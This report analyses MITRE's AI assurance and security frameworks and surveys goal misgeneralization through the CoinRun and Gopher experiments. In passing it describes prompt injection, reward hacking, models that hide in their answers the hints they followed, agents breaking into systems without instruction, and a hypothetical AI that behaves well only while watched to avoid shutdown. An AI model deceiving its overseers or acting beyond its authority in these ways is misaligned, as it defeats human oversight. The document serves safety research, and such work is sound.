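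Both main hazards can arise without an adversary. The precaution against mistaken identity could also work against causes nobody had thought of. Suppose the right patient always had the bed nearest the door in training, and the robot learned to go to that bed rather than to the patient. In a different ward, it would travel competently to the wrong person. An independent identity check could still stop it from recording the reading, even if the designers had never imagined this failure. A team that lists harmful outcomes can sometimes guard against them without knowing what would cause them.

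The pilot is limited evidence that the process works. MITRE built the robot, assessed it and judged the result. The team wrote procedures for looking after the robot over its lifetime but didn't carry them out, so the pilot can't show whether a plan keeps a system safe through years of changes. No second team assessed the robot without the process, so any careful review might have found some of the 58 risks.

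In the other pilots, the report from the first step turned out to be valuable by itself, so an agency can stop there and still learn something. In one pilot, the problem was how the designers had captured and used expert knowledge of the task, which Robbins and colleagues cite as an example of a concern with no standard metric. Problems that are hard to test are easier to leave out of the process, because its plan asks for testable requirements and risks.

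### Testing for the Defense Department

MITRE's clearest example of assurance work for a named agency is for the Pentagon. *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues, 2024) lists as its sponsor the office for Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments, which deals with testing new systems during development. The paper is about *model-based systems engineering*, in which engineers describe a system in a shared digital model instead of across many documents.

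MITRE has also written recommendations, called SEPTAR, for the same office. According to Pomales (2025), a June 2025 presentation, the aims are for AI-enabled systems to arrive on time, stay within budget and perform well enough for the mission. The main idea is that testers should find out how developers built a system so that they know what to test later. For instance, a tester who learns that an image classifier was trained only on daylight photographs knows to test it on photographs taken at night.

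*Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025), a later presentation, applies this idea to the trustworthiness of AI-enabled systems (AIES). The tester measures trustworthiness partly from the development process and uses the result to plan the necessary tests, and neither step depends on an attacker.

There isn't much evidence yet that the guidance is being used. In June 2025 the office was willing to try it with real projects but was still looking for four or five programs to take part. MITRE's description of the benefits was still mostly a prediction.

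MITRE has also worked with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and Teague (2025) propose a framework that requires a project to support its claims about its system with evidence. Kapusta works for MITRE and also helped write the 2024 process, while Jin and Teague work for the Pentagon office. Their joint authorship suggests that the office wanted to shape the method as well as receive advice about it, but we can't infer from it whether any program has adopted the framework.

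### The AI Assurance and Discovery Lab

MITRE has an AI assurance laboratory at its headquarters in McLean, Virginia. Senator Mark Warner and Representatives Don Beyer and Gerry Connolly attended the opening, according to FedScoop's *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks*. MITRE offers the lab's services to federal agencies and private companies, and expects it to evaluate AI systems for uses such as national security, healthcare and transportation. Staff can rearrange the space to simulate a particular workplace and observe people using an AI system there.

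Robbins and colleagues list eight of the lab's resources. Only two start from an attacker: the mitigations from ATLAS, and a guide to red teaming. The other six are:

- a protocol for finding out what could go wrong with a proposed system;
- a searchable knowledge base of metrics, datasets, methods, tools and earlier investigations;
- a sandbox for testing applications built on large language models, for example to see how often they invent facts;
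- a web-based platform that records how people respond to an AI system;
- templates for assurance plans;
- a tool that helps government buyers analyze what vendors send them.

FedScoop adds that the lab will test systems for bias.

The platform for studying users is a good example of what an attack catalogue can't provide. Staff who trust a system too much may approve its mistakes, and staff who distrust it may ignore good advice. Someone has to watch people work with the system to find out which is happening.

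The lab carried out the five pilots, and MITRE (2025) still described it as active in September 2025. MITRE's claims for the lab have become rather strong. In the September article, MITRE says the lab ensures that AI systems "perform as needed, with acceptable levels of risk", and its web page *AI Assurance* credits the lab with setting "the gold standard". Robbins and colleagues are more careful, calling the science and engineering of AI assurance "nascent" and acknowledging large gaps in applying its tools to specific uses. Agency readers should probably trust the engineers' version.

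### SAFE-AI and the security rules agencies already follow

Federal agencies generally secure their computer systems by following the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step procedure from NIST, the standards agency. As part of it, they choose *controls*, or protective measures, from a long NIST catalogue. That catalogue had no edition for AI when Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) wrote *SAFE-AI* to fill that gap.

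SAFE-AI matches threats from ATLAS to security controls that agencies already know. It does this separately for four parts of a system: the computing environment, the software platform, the model and the data. For the threat that an adversary destroys or corrupts a model, for example, the controls recommended for the computing environment include enforcing access rules, giving each user the fewest permissions they need, and switching off unused functions. SAFE-AI selects 100 controls in all and gives assessors questions to ask the system's owners. It changes only three of the seven steps in the existing security review process, so agencies can add AI to their reviews without learning a new procedure.

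It also includes a note for each threat on the risk that remains after controls are applied. According to the notes on prompt injection, for instance, malicious prompts can arrive from any data source the agency doesn't control, which limits how well the defenses can work.

The title page names no sponsor, but two entries offer clues. One warns about forms that arrive "without an IRS gatekeeper", and the other discusses the danger that altered documents pose to Google software that reads them. Part of the work may have begun with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose parent department, the Treasury, co-sponsors one of MITRE's research centers. This is only an inference, and it doesn't show that the IRS uses the framework.

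SAFE-AI does need an attacker, at least officially. Kressel and colleagues limit its scope to security and leave out fairness, explainability and reliability. They do add a note that accidental threats can have similar consequences and that defenders should address them. But their table has no separate place for accidents, and each of its 40 threats comes with at least one technique from ATLAS or ATT&CK. Some of the matches are odd:

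| Threat in SAFE-AI | How it can arise without an attacker | Technique given |
|---|---|---|
| AI bias | The training data is unrepresentative | Poison Training Data |
| Configuration errors | Someone chooses a wrong setting and nobody notices | Active Scanning |
| Excessive agency | An AI component has more permissions or autonomy than it needs | Command and Scripting Interpreter; LLM Plugin Compromise; User Execution |
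| Automation bots with broad permissions | A bot makes an error and damages data | Command and Scripting Interpreter |

The entry on bias mentions both accidental and malicious causes, but the only technique listed with it is an attack. An analyst who counted incidents by technique would record an agency's careless choice of data as poisoning, and might recommend restricting access to the data when the agency needed better data.

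SAFE-AI also reproduces a NIST list of twelve AI risks. At least four commonly arise without an attacker: confident false statements, environmental damage, harmful bias, and people relying on AI too much. The table of threats has an entry for bias but none for the other three.

Even so, many of the controls would help whatever the cause of the harm. For excessive agency, Kressel and colleagues recommend giving an AI component only the tools and permissions it needs and requiring a human to approve its actions. Those limits constrain an agent that has misunderstood its task as well as one that an intruder has hijacked. Their note on residual risk, that it may be hard to foresee all the ways an AI component's agency could cause trouble, also applies to accidents. SAFE-AI is therefore more useful for accidents than its scope suggests, though only for those that good security happens to prevent.

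SAFE-AI may also date quickly. It appeared in April 2025, before ATLAS gained a large batch of techniques about AI agents that September. In August 2025, NIST invited comments on a plan to adapt its own controls to AI systems, which would give agencies official guidance in place of MITRE's.

### Sharing reports of incidents

MITRE has a confidential scheme for reporting attacks, called AI Incident Sharing. It launched in October 2024, according to *The AI Threat Mitigation Playbook*, an online guide. Robbins and colleagues had already planned to add anonymized incidents from the ATLAS community to the lab's knowledge base, where people assessing other systems could find them.

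The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the scheme is used. Regularly publishing the number of reports, without names, would help.

Sharing information about accidents would be just as valuable. If the hospital robot kept getting lost near a certain kind of glass door, other hospitals would want to know. Every assurance plan is supposed to include a way to receive reports of problems, whatever their cause, so agencies that follow the process should already be collecting this information. SAFE-AI even tells them to share information about errors with incident databases, for the sensible but narrow reason that an error may turn out to be the first sign of an attack.

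### NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile

MITRE's staff also help to write official guidance. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which advises organizations that have to fit AI into their cybersecurity programs. Seven of its nine authors are from MITRE. One of them, Marissa Dotter, also co-wrote the account of how ATLAS grows with help from industry. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which MITRE helps to staff, produced the draft.

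The draft covers three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the third is entirely about adversaries. Under the second, for example, Megas and colleagues suggest using AI to prioritize which systems to restore after an incident, or to predict when equipment will reach the end of its life. They also acknowledge that AI can make mistakes and give confident wrong answers, and that it tends to be harder to predict than other computer systems.

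But the draft covers only cybersecurity. An agency worried that its chatbot gives people wrong tax advice would need other guidance, such as NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework, which includes reliability and fairness among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. Keeping the guidance separate is reasonable as long as the agency knows about both documents and has someone responsible for each.

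The draft is too new to have a record of use. NIST took comments on it until 30 January 2026, held a workshop that month, and ran three online working sessions in April and May. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile* (SI is "super intelligence", the government's new term), lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". According to an announcement of the working sessions on a site of the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, coverage of AI agents will be stronger. That could matter for accidents as well as attacks, because an agent with access to an agency's network can do damage in either case.

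### Are the limits of ATLAS also limits of MITRE?

MITRE's assurance process could record failures such as bias, drift, confusing screens and lost robots without treating them as attacks. MITRE's earlier *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them* (2020) also concerned failures of design and use.

But an agency is more likely to encounter the attacker-centred side of MITRE's work. SAFE-AI fits into security reviews that agencies already carry out, and an official who ignores it may have to explain why at the next review. By contrast, an agency has to choose to run the assurance process, pay for it and find staff. ATLAS also gives attacks agreed names and has monthly releases, while assurance is far more fragmented. *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, by Ward, Stanley and colleagues, counts more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports but finds no standard approach, so choosing a framework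 would probably take an official as long as learning to use ATLAS. Ward, Stanley and colleagues' own guide for MITRE is meant to help people discover risks, including risks to the organizations and communities around a system.

The assurance process also has a limit unrelated to attackers. Robbins and colleagues think assuring AI in general isn't very useful, or even feasible, and would instead assess each system for its particular use. They cite MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) for the similar view that regulation should take account of how people use AI and build on the existing regulators in each sector. Assessing each use makes sense for the robot, because the risk of mistaking one patient for another arises only when it works with patients.

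MITRE's assurance work is less effective for a fault inside a general-purpose model that many agencies use. Robbins and colleagues suggest that the general risks of such models "may already be well understood" and that mission-specific risks are the ones that need attention. That seems optimistic, especially as the same paper warns that nobody will fully understand AI's risks anytime soon. Kressel and colleagues point out that most organizations get their language models from someone else and have little or no way to determine the risks of running them. If a model has learned an unwanted goal in training, every agency that uses it has the same problem and would have to discover it separately, without having seen the training. An agency can restrict what the model can do and monitor its behavior, but the developer is much better placed to find out what it has learned.

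## What goes wrong in AI systems when nobody is attacking?

Even a model's developer mostly sees how it behaves in training and in tests. A model that has learned what its designers intended may behave the same way there as one that has learned something else that happened to earn the same results. The difference appears only when circumstances change.

One such failure is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The training signal was correct, so engineers can't fix the problem by finding an error in it.

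### What counts as pursuing the wrong goal?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the failure in *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts itself to earn more. The *intended objective* is the reward the designers chose, and the *behavioral objective* is the reward the program appears to be maximizing in a new environment. In goal misgeneralization, the program earns little of the intended reward because it capably pursues the behavioral objective instead.

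The word "appears" needs some care, since a program that blunders about can also look as if it were after something. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of the path τ that a program takes through its surroundings. One treats the program as an agent that is pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a device, a fixed set of reactions with no aim. On the agent explanation, the probability of the path is

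P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) × P(R), summed over every possible reward R.

Here P(R) is how plausible each reward was beforehand, and P(τ | R) is the chance that a program pursuing that reward would take that path. The device explanation has a matching formula, with sets of reactions in place of rewards. A program has misgeneralized its goal if it earns a low reward and its paths are more probable, on average, under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

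Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on simulated paths through a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led efficiently to the target's former location, the calculation gave a 99.99 percent probability that an agent had produced it. When a path wandered at random until it met a memorized route, the probability was under 7 percent. So the definition can distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, at least in a very small environment. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so anything as complicated as a chatbot has to be judged by its behavior.

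Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a looser definition that covers any system that learns. In their sense, a system has a goal if its behavior amounts to doing some task well, even if it has no internal representation of the goal or desire to achieve it. They also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra tuning, to exclude failures caused by a lack of ability.

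### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player's character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. A program generates the levels, so the supply is almost endless. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

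They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and got over the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, since the agent got it only for reaching the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward didn't favor learning one over the other. Going right doesn't require the agent to recognize coins, and Langosco and colleagues think agents tend to learn such substitute goals, or *proxies*, when they are easier to learn than the intended goal.

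They also made the wall passable to find out whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest value just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses the moves had learned different wrong goals. An engineer who inspected only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

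Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agents learned to collect the coin wherever it was, even though its position in training varied only within the rightmost fifth of the level.

The two groups got slightly different results on how fully the original agent ignored the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so both groups measured how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin slightly less often when it was visible than when it was invisible, so it may have been weakly attracted to it. Shah and colleagues' agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

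A little variety in training doesn't always work so well. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

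In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. That was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape and not color, and nothing in the training showed which they meant.

A designer also has to think of the right things to vary. The coin's fixed position is obvious in hindsight, but a realistic task has countless features that stay fixed in training, such as the absence of a world war or a pandemic, which Shah and colleagues mention. They imagine an assistant that learned before COVID-19 to book its user's meetings with friends in restaurants, and then argues with her when she asks for a video call during the pandemic.

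One alternative is to let the system keep learning after the change. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that an agent that kept learning in levels with moved coins came to pursue the right goal, even without reward information there. This is encouraging, but the agent first had to encounter the changed levels, and in a hospital or on a road that first encounter may do the harm.

### A language model that asked "What's 6?"

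Shah and colleagues also found the failure in a language model that had no reinforcement learning for the task. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), ten sample dialogues in which a computer helps a person evaluate a sum such as *x* + *y* − 3 by asking for the value of each unknown and then giving the answer. Each sample had exactly two unknowns.

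Gopher performed well when there were one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it generated a pointless question before answering. When the user wanted the value of 6 + 2, Gopher generated the question "What's 6?" The user replied "6", and Gopher then gave the correct answer, 8.

The model could clearly do the arithmetic. But every sample included at least one question, so the samples fitted "ask something, then answer" as well as "ask for whatever you don't know". The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but this didn't prevent the mistake.

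The cause of the failure is less certain in another of their examples. OpenAI used human ratings to tune InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet the model gave detailed tips on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, and it learned to be informative whatever the question. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the training signal was at fault. Shah and colleagues couldn't tell which failure had occurred, even though the model and an account of its training had been published.

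### Does it still happen in current models?

Greater capability alone doesn't remove the problem. Much more capable models have replaced Gopher and the CoinRun agents, but a model can be very good at a task and still have learned it from examples that fit more than one goal.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. In the biased part of the training, the correct answer to every question was option A. Every label was accurate, but the models learned to choose answers by their position. Their behavior also shifted on kinds of material they had never trained on.

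That kind of error can be hard to notice from outside. The same paper cites a 2023 experiment in which the correct option was always A in the prompt's examples. Models wrote out reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 percent. The paper also cites a 2026 study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before answering. In 55.4 percent of the cases where these models followed a misleading hint, they acknowledged the hint in their thoughts but not in their answers.

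Work on prevention has made some progress. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that training for the best average result on a fixed set of situations can cause goal misgeneralization. Situations that separate the right goal from the proxy may be so rare that they hardly affect the average. The paper's alternative is to minimize the worst *regret*, the gap between what the agent achieved and the best it could have achieved. An agent that ignores a moved coin has a large regret in that level, so the level matters however rare it is. Early results are promising, but according to the paper, current versions of the method don't prevent every case.

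*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, warns that on long tasks, a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. One possible safeguard is a second model that grades each step of the agent's reasoning, but the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where a step is right or wrong by itself. An agent pursuing the wrong goal may take steps that each look reasonable, and the review finds no evidence that step-by-step grading would detect the wrong goal.

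Researchers have also found a related effect called *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow subject, such as bad advice of one type, makes a language model behave badly in general. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses this alongside goal misgeneralization as another way that training can have broader effects than intended. It isn't quite the same failure, since the bad advice is itself a poor training signal. But the paper also cites a 2023 finding that further training can weaken a model's safety even when the data is harmless and has no obvious fault.

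This recent work is good evidence that current methods can still produce the failure. It is much weaker evidence of how often they do, because researchers generally set up the training so that a proxy would be available.

### Other failures without an attacker

In *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, the mistake is in the objective. Suppose CoinRun's designers had rewarded the agent for every step to the right. It would have run past a coin in the middle of the level, just as the real agent did, but it would have received full reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how well the agent scores on its training reward, which is high in specification gaming and low in goal misgeneralization. Specification gaming calls for a better reward, but that wouldn't have helped the real CoinRun agent, which needed more varied levels.

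A system can have both problems, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. For example, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* warns that human feedback may reward answers for looking correct when the task isn't done. That is a flaw in the objective, but a model trained on such feedback might also learn to please a particular sort of rater and keep doing so with users who want something else.

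A system can also lose its competence when conditions change. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that showed both this failure and goal misgeneralization. It learned to visit colored spheres in the right order, with a penalty for each wrong sphere, often alongside a bot that already knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they instead swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully, even though it could see the penalties, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

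The second result was more damaging because the agent could still navigate well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why this matters for improving such a system. A program might predict the consequences of its actions and then pick the outcome it rates highest. Better predictions will make it more competent, which is the remedy for an upside-down view. But if its ratings are skewed, better predictions will also help it reach the wrong outcome.

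The cause could be an attack or an accident, as with the stop sign hidden by tape or by snow. The agent would have followed the misleading bot whether somebody had sent it in or it had turned up by chance.

Misconfiguration is much more ordinary. In 2026, Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that a company's accounting agent had got caught in a loop. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, the agent made more than 15,000 expensive requests to other software in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted the company's transactions.

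Help Net Security presents this as an example of weak controls. A limit on spending or repeated requests would have stopped the loop early, even if a flaw in the agent started it. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent was competently pursuing some other goal. An intruder could have caused the same bill on purpose, which ATLAS lists as a technique called Cost Harvesting.

Finally, harm can come from several systems that each work as intended. Suppose two online shops use programs that set prices based on each other's. One always charges slightly less than its rival, to win customers. The other always charges a good deal more, because its owner plans to buy the item from the cheaper shop after making a sale. Each rule is sensible alone, and testing either program by itself would reveal nothing wrong, but together they can push the price up without limit.

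### How common are failures without an attacker?

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, and the law firm BNH.AI analyzed 169 media-reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95 percent of them, all but about eight, did not involve an attacker.

Brennen's examples of unintentional failures include discrimination, user error, decisions a system had no authority to make, and data drift. The intentional examples are poisoning, model theft and other attacks on AI systems. None is a crime committed with AI, such as fraud with a cloned voice. If the analysts counted few such crimes, the share of incidents involving ill intent would be somewhat higher than 5 percent.

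*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a much larger collection, gives a different picture. It gathers risks described in existing lists and classifications. The latest version of this Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project, from March 2026, contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It sorts them by what causes the risk (a human, an AI system, or something else), whether the risk is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

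By intent, the risks split evenly: 35 percent are intentional, 35 percent are unintentional, and for the other 30 percent the original document didn't make it clear. Adding up the published figures for the different stages of deployment gives this breakdown by cause:

| Cause of the risk | Intentional (%) | Unintentional (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23 | 9 | 5 |
| AI system | 8 | 20 | 12 |
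| Interaction between the two, or unclear | 2 | 4 | 12 |

The numbers add up to a little less than 100 because Slattery and colleagues don't print values under 2 percent. The table's split by intent doesn't separate attacks from accidents. Only 23 percent of the risks are intentional acts by humans, and some of those have no adversary. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the repository's term "intentional" as "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", which requires no malice. If a company automates jobs and expects to lay people off, the layoffs would count as intentional.

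The definition is hard to apply to goal misgeneralization. Whether the CoinRun agent's running past the coin counts as "intentional" or "unintentional" depends on whose goal we mean. Its designers hadn't expected that outcome, but it was what one would expect from an agent whose goal was to go right. The same doubt would arise over the AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026 without instructions to do so. Slattery and colleagues avoid the problem by following the wording of each original document, so two similar risks can end up in different columns.

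The repository and the In-Q-Tel analysis don't contradict each other, because In-Q-Tel counted events and the repository counts entries on lists. A danger that ten documents mention can appear ten times in the repository even if it has never happened, while a common, boring fault may appear once. Only 7 percent of the documents cover harm from several AI systems interacting. That figure reflects what list writers have considered so far, and is very little evidence of how often the harm occurs. The MIT AI Risk Initiative itself recommends keeping reported incidents apart from predicted risks, and it tracks incidents separately.

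The sorting is also uncertain, because one reviewer classified each risk and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would classify them the same way. The even split between intentional and unintentional risks is probably a fair summary of what the documents discuss, but a difference of a few percentage points wouldn't mean much.

### What can't incident counts show?

In-Q-Tel's 95 percent figure doesn't mean that 95 percent of the danger from AI comes from accidents, or that an agency should spend its safety budget in that proportion.

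The sample depends on what journalists found out and thought worth reporting. A biased hiring tool makes a good story, and the people it rejects have reason to complain. The theft of a model may never become public, and journalists rarely write about small errors that staff notice and correct. These two omissions bias the share in opposite directions, and we don't know which has the larger effect.

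A count of incidents also gives each one equal weight, even though one successful attack on a power grid could do more damage than a hundred cases of a chatbot being rude. It doesn't show how risky a given system is either, because that requires knowing how many systems were running without trouble. The MIT repository doesn't fill these gaps, as Slattery and colleagues don't try to record how likely or how severe each risk is.

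The In-Q-Tel sample is also old. It ends in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot and before companies gave AI agents access to their accounts and email. Attackers now have more to gain from AI systems, but agents can also do more damage by accident than a program that only classifies pictures. The share of cases without an attacker could therefore have risen or fallen since then.

Goal misgeneralization is especially hard to count because an incident report usually describes what happened, not what the system had learned. Shah and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and a pneumonia detector that gave more positive results for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. To a patient, either error is a wrong diagnosis. Researchers had to examine the systems to discover the role of the ruler and the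 hospital, much as they had to move the coin to see what the CoinRun agent was doing.

Official categories may not capture the difference either. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose separating attacks on AI from misuse and malfunction. Their examples of malfunction include reward hacking, specification gaming and hallucinations (confident false statements). Goal misgeneralization would presumably count as malfunction too, but an agency that recorded only "malfunction" couldn't later tell how many of its cases were goal misgeneralization.

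Nobody knows how common goal misgeneralization is. Shah and colleagues admit that many of their examples don't help answer this, because they designed those examples to fail. They suggest measuring it more directly by varying features that stayed fixed in training, one at a time, and recording what fraction of them lead the system to pursue the wrong goal. A developer could do this before releasing a system, so it doesn't require anyone to be hurt first.

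Even that would miss the case that worries them most, a hypothetical AI system that has learned an undesired goal and knows that its operators will shut it down if it misbehaves. It would act like a well-behaved system for as long as it expected to be caught. No such system appears in the incident records, but the records would look the same if one existed and hadn't yet misbehaved.

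## Could goal misgeneralization be entered in ATLAS?

The CoinRun agent is a good test case because little about it is in doubt. Langosco and colleagues chose its reward, generated its training levels and watched it run past the coin after they moved the coin. If ATLAS can include any example of goal misgeneralization, it should be able to include this one.

To write the entry, an analyst would have to choose a tactic, describe a technique, cite a procedure (a particular way an adversary has carried out the technique), write a case study and suggest mitigations. The natural standard for judging the entry is MITRE's rules for ATT&CK. Strom and colleagues meant them partly as a guide for people building similar catalogues for other technologies, as MITRE later did with ATLAS.

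### MITRE's design rules

The most important rule here is to keep the adversary's perspective. Many security models start from the defender, for example by listing the properties a system should preserve or scoring how serious each vulnerability is. Strom and colleagues think this gives analysts too little context. From an alert alone, analysts learn only that something happened on one machine. If they ask what an intruder would have wanted from that event, they can work out what probably came before it and what may come next.

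Entries must also be based on observed use. Most come from public reports of intrusions. MITRE accepts published research on attacking systems too, because adversaries tend to copy it, but tries to exclude techniques that are too difficult or too ineffective to be worth using.

The last rule is that a technique should be broader than a single tool but specific enough for a defender to connect it to particular countermeasures. "Take control of the network" is too broad to defend against directly. A single piece of malicious software is too narrow, because an intruder can swap it for another.

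Goal misgeneralization would do well on observation, because researchers have seen it repeatedly. It would also do well on detail, because it is narrower than "the AI made a mistake", broader than "the agent ran past a coin", and suggests a remedy, more varied training. It would be harder to describe from an adversary's perspective, because the CoinRun agent had no adversary.

### The tactic

All sixteen tactic definitions in MITRE's July 2026 file open with "The adversary is", and fourteen continue with "trying to". Impact is the closest tactic to the CoinRun failure, since it includes attempts to disrupt an AI system or erode confidence in it. People probably would lose confidence in an agent that ignored the coin it was supposed to collect, but nobody was trying to cause that.

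The analyst can't solve this by choosing a tactic from the behavior alone, because the same behavior can belong to different tactics depending on the aim behind it. Strom and colleagues give the example of an intruder who deletes files. The deletion belongs under Defense Evasion if the intruder wants to avoid detection, and under Impact if the intruder wants to destroy the data.

MITRE adds tactics when the existing ones turn out to be too narrow. ATT&CK had no Impact tactic until 2019 because its early versions focused on intruders who steal information. Ransomware and disk-wiping software then made the gap obvious. But a new tactic still has to describe an adversary's goal that the catalogue lacks. "Go right" was the agent's own goal, so it would qualify only if the agent counted as the adversary, which is a separate argument.

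### The technique

Strom and colleagues list six factors for deciding whether something is a distinct technique. Applied to the CoinRun agent, they give these answers:

| Factor | What the analyst needs to know | Answer for the CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the technique achieves for the adversary | Nothing |
| Actions | How the adversary performs it | Nobody performs it; the agent learned it in training |
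| Use | Which adversaries use it | None |
| Requirements | What has to be in place | Training levels in which "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward, and a later level in which they don't |
| Detection | What would reveal it | Tests with the coin in different places |
| Mitigations | What would prevent it | Some training levels with the coin elsewhere |

An analyst would have nothing to enter about goal misgeneralization's objective, actions or use, but would have good information about its requirements, detection and mitigations. A developer trying to avoid the failure would mostly need this second set of information. So the reasons goal misgeneralization doesn't qualify as a technique have little to do with how useful the information is.

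Strom and colleagues also want analysts to consider whether a new technique would help the people who use the catalogue. The case for adding goal misgeneralization is weaker here, because ATLAS's users are largely security teams. A bank's security staff can block an intruder's account, but they usually can't retrain a model the bank bought.

### Procedure, evidence and case study

In ATT&CK, a procedure is what a particular adversary did. An example would be APT28, an intrusion group linked to Russia, using a Windows scripting tool to pull passwords out of a computer's memory. The only people who did anything to the CoinRun agent were the researchers. An analyst could call them a red team and give "moved the coin" as their procedure. That would describe the test fairly, but by the time they moved the coin, the agent had already learned to go right.

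The maturity label also produces an odd result. The failure has occurred in research, which suggests Feasible, the lowest grade. Realized requires a real adversary to have used the technique, so even if thousands of household robots made the same kind of mistake in people's homes every day, the entry would rank below an attack that one criminal had used once.

None of the four platform labels quite fits the CoinRun agent, which doesn't classify things or produce text. Agentic AI is probably the closest, but the agent plays a game rather than operating software tools. MITRE could fix this minor problem with a broader definition.

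The case study is harder to fix because the CoinRun example contains no techniques. It resembles Training Data Poisoning, since the flaw was in the training levels and MITRE's description includes adversaries who interfere with how data is collected, but CoinRun involved no adversary.

This would go against MITRE's own guidance, in which Strom and colleagues warn analysts not to assume that an adversary used a technique unless the report states it or the events could not have happened any other way. The coin's position in training can be explained without an adversary, because it was an ordinary design choice.

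### When someone exploits the failure

ATLAS can describe goal misgeneralization much better when there is an attacker. Suppose the hospital robot had learned to go to the bed nearest the door. A man planning a false insurance claim notices this and arranges for a seriously ill patient to have the bed by the door while he lies further in. When a nurse sends the robot to measure the man, it measures the other patient and puts the readings in the man's record.

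The analyst can now write most of the case study. Watching the robot at work is AI-Enabled Product or Service, ATLAS's name for learning about a model through a product that uses it. Moving the beds is Physical Environment Access, in which an adversary influences a model through the place where it gets its data. The fraudulent payment is Financial Harm, a sub-technique of External Harms.

None of these labels identifies the flaw that made the fraud possible. Evade AI Model and Craft Adversarial Data come close, but both concern inputs that stop a model from recognizing what is in front of it. The bed by the door is real and the robot may recognize it correctly, so a filter for doctored images would find nothing. Strom and colleagues treat a difference in detection or mitigation as a reason to consider a separate technique. There is therefore a reasonable case for a new one, perhaps called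 "Exploit Misgeneralized Goal".

There is also a precedent against giving goal misgeneralization a separate entry. Strom and colleagues decide that SQL injection doesn't need its own technique and include it as a detail under Exploit Public-Facing Application. They reason that it is another way to exploit a badly designed application, and that defenders deal with its variations in much the same way. MITRE might likewise give goal misgeneralization only a sentence under Physical Environment Access.

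ATLAS already treats hallucinations in a similar way. Language models that write code sometimes recommend a software package that doesn't exist. Normally, a programmer who tries to install it gets an error message. But an adversary can find out which names a model tends to invent and publish malicious software under one of them. A programmer who follows the model's recommendation may then install it. MITRE mentions this under AI Supply Chain Compromise and refers to a technique called Publish Hallucinated Entities. Another ATLAS entry lists hallucinations and jailbreaks as vulnerabilities an adversary might look for.

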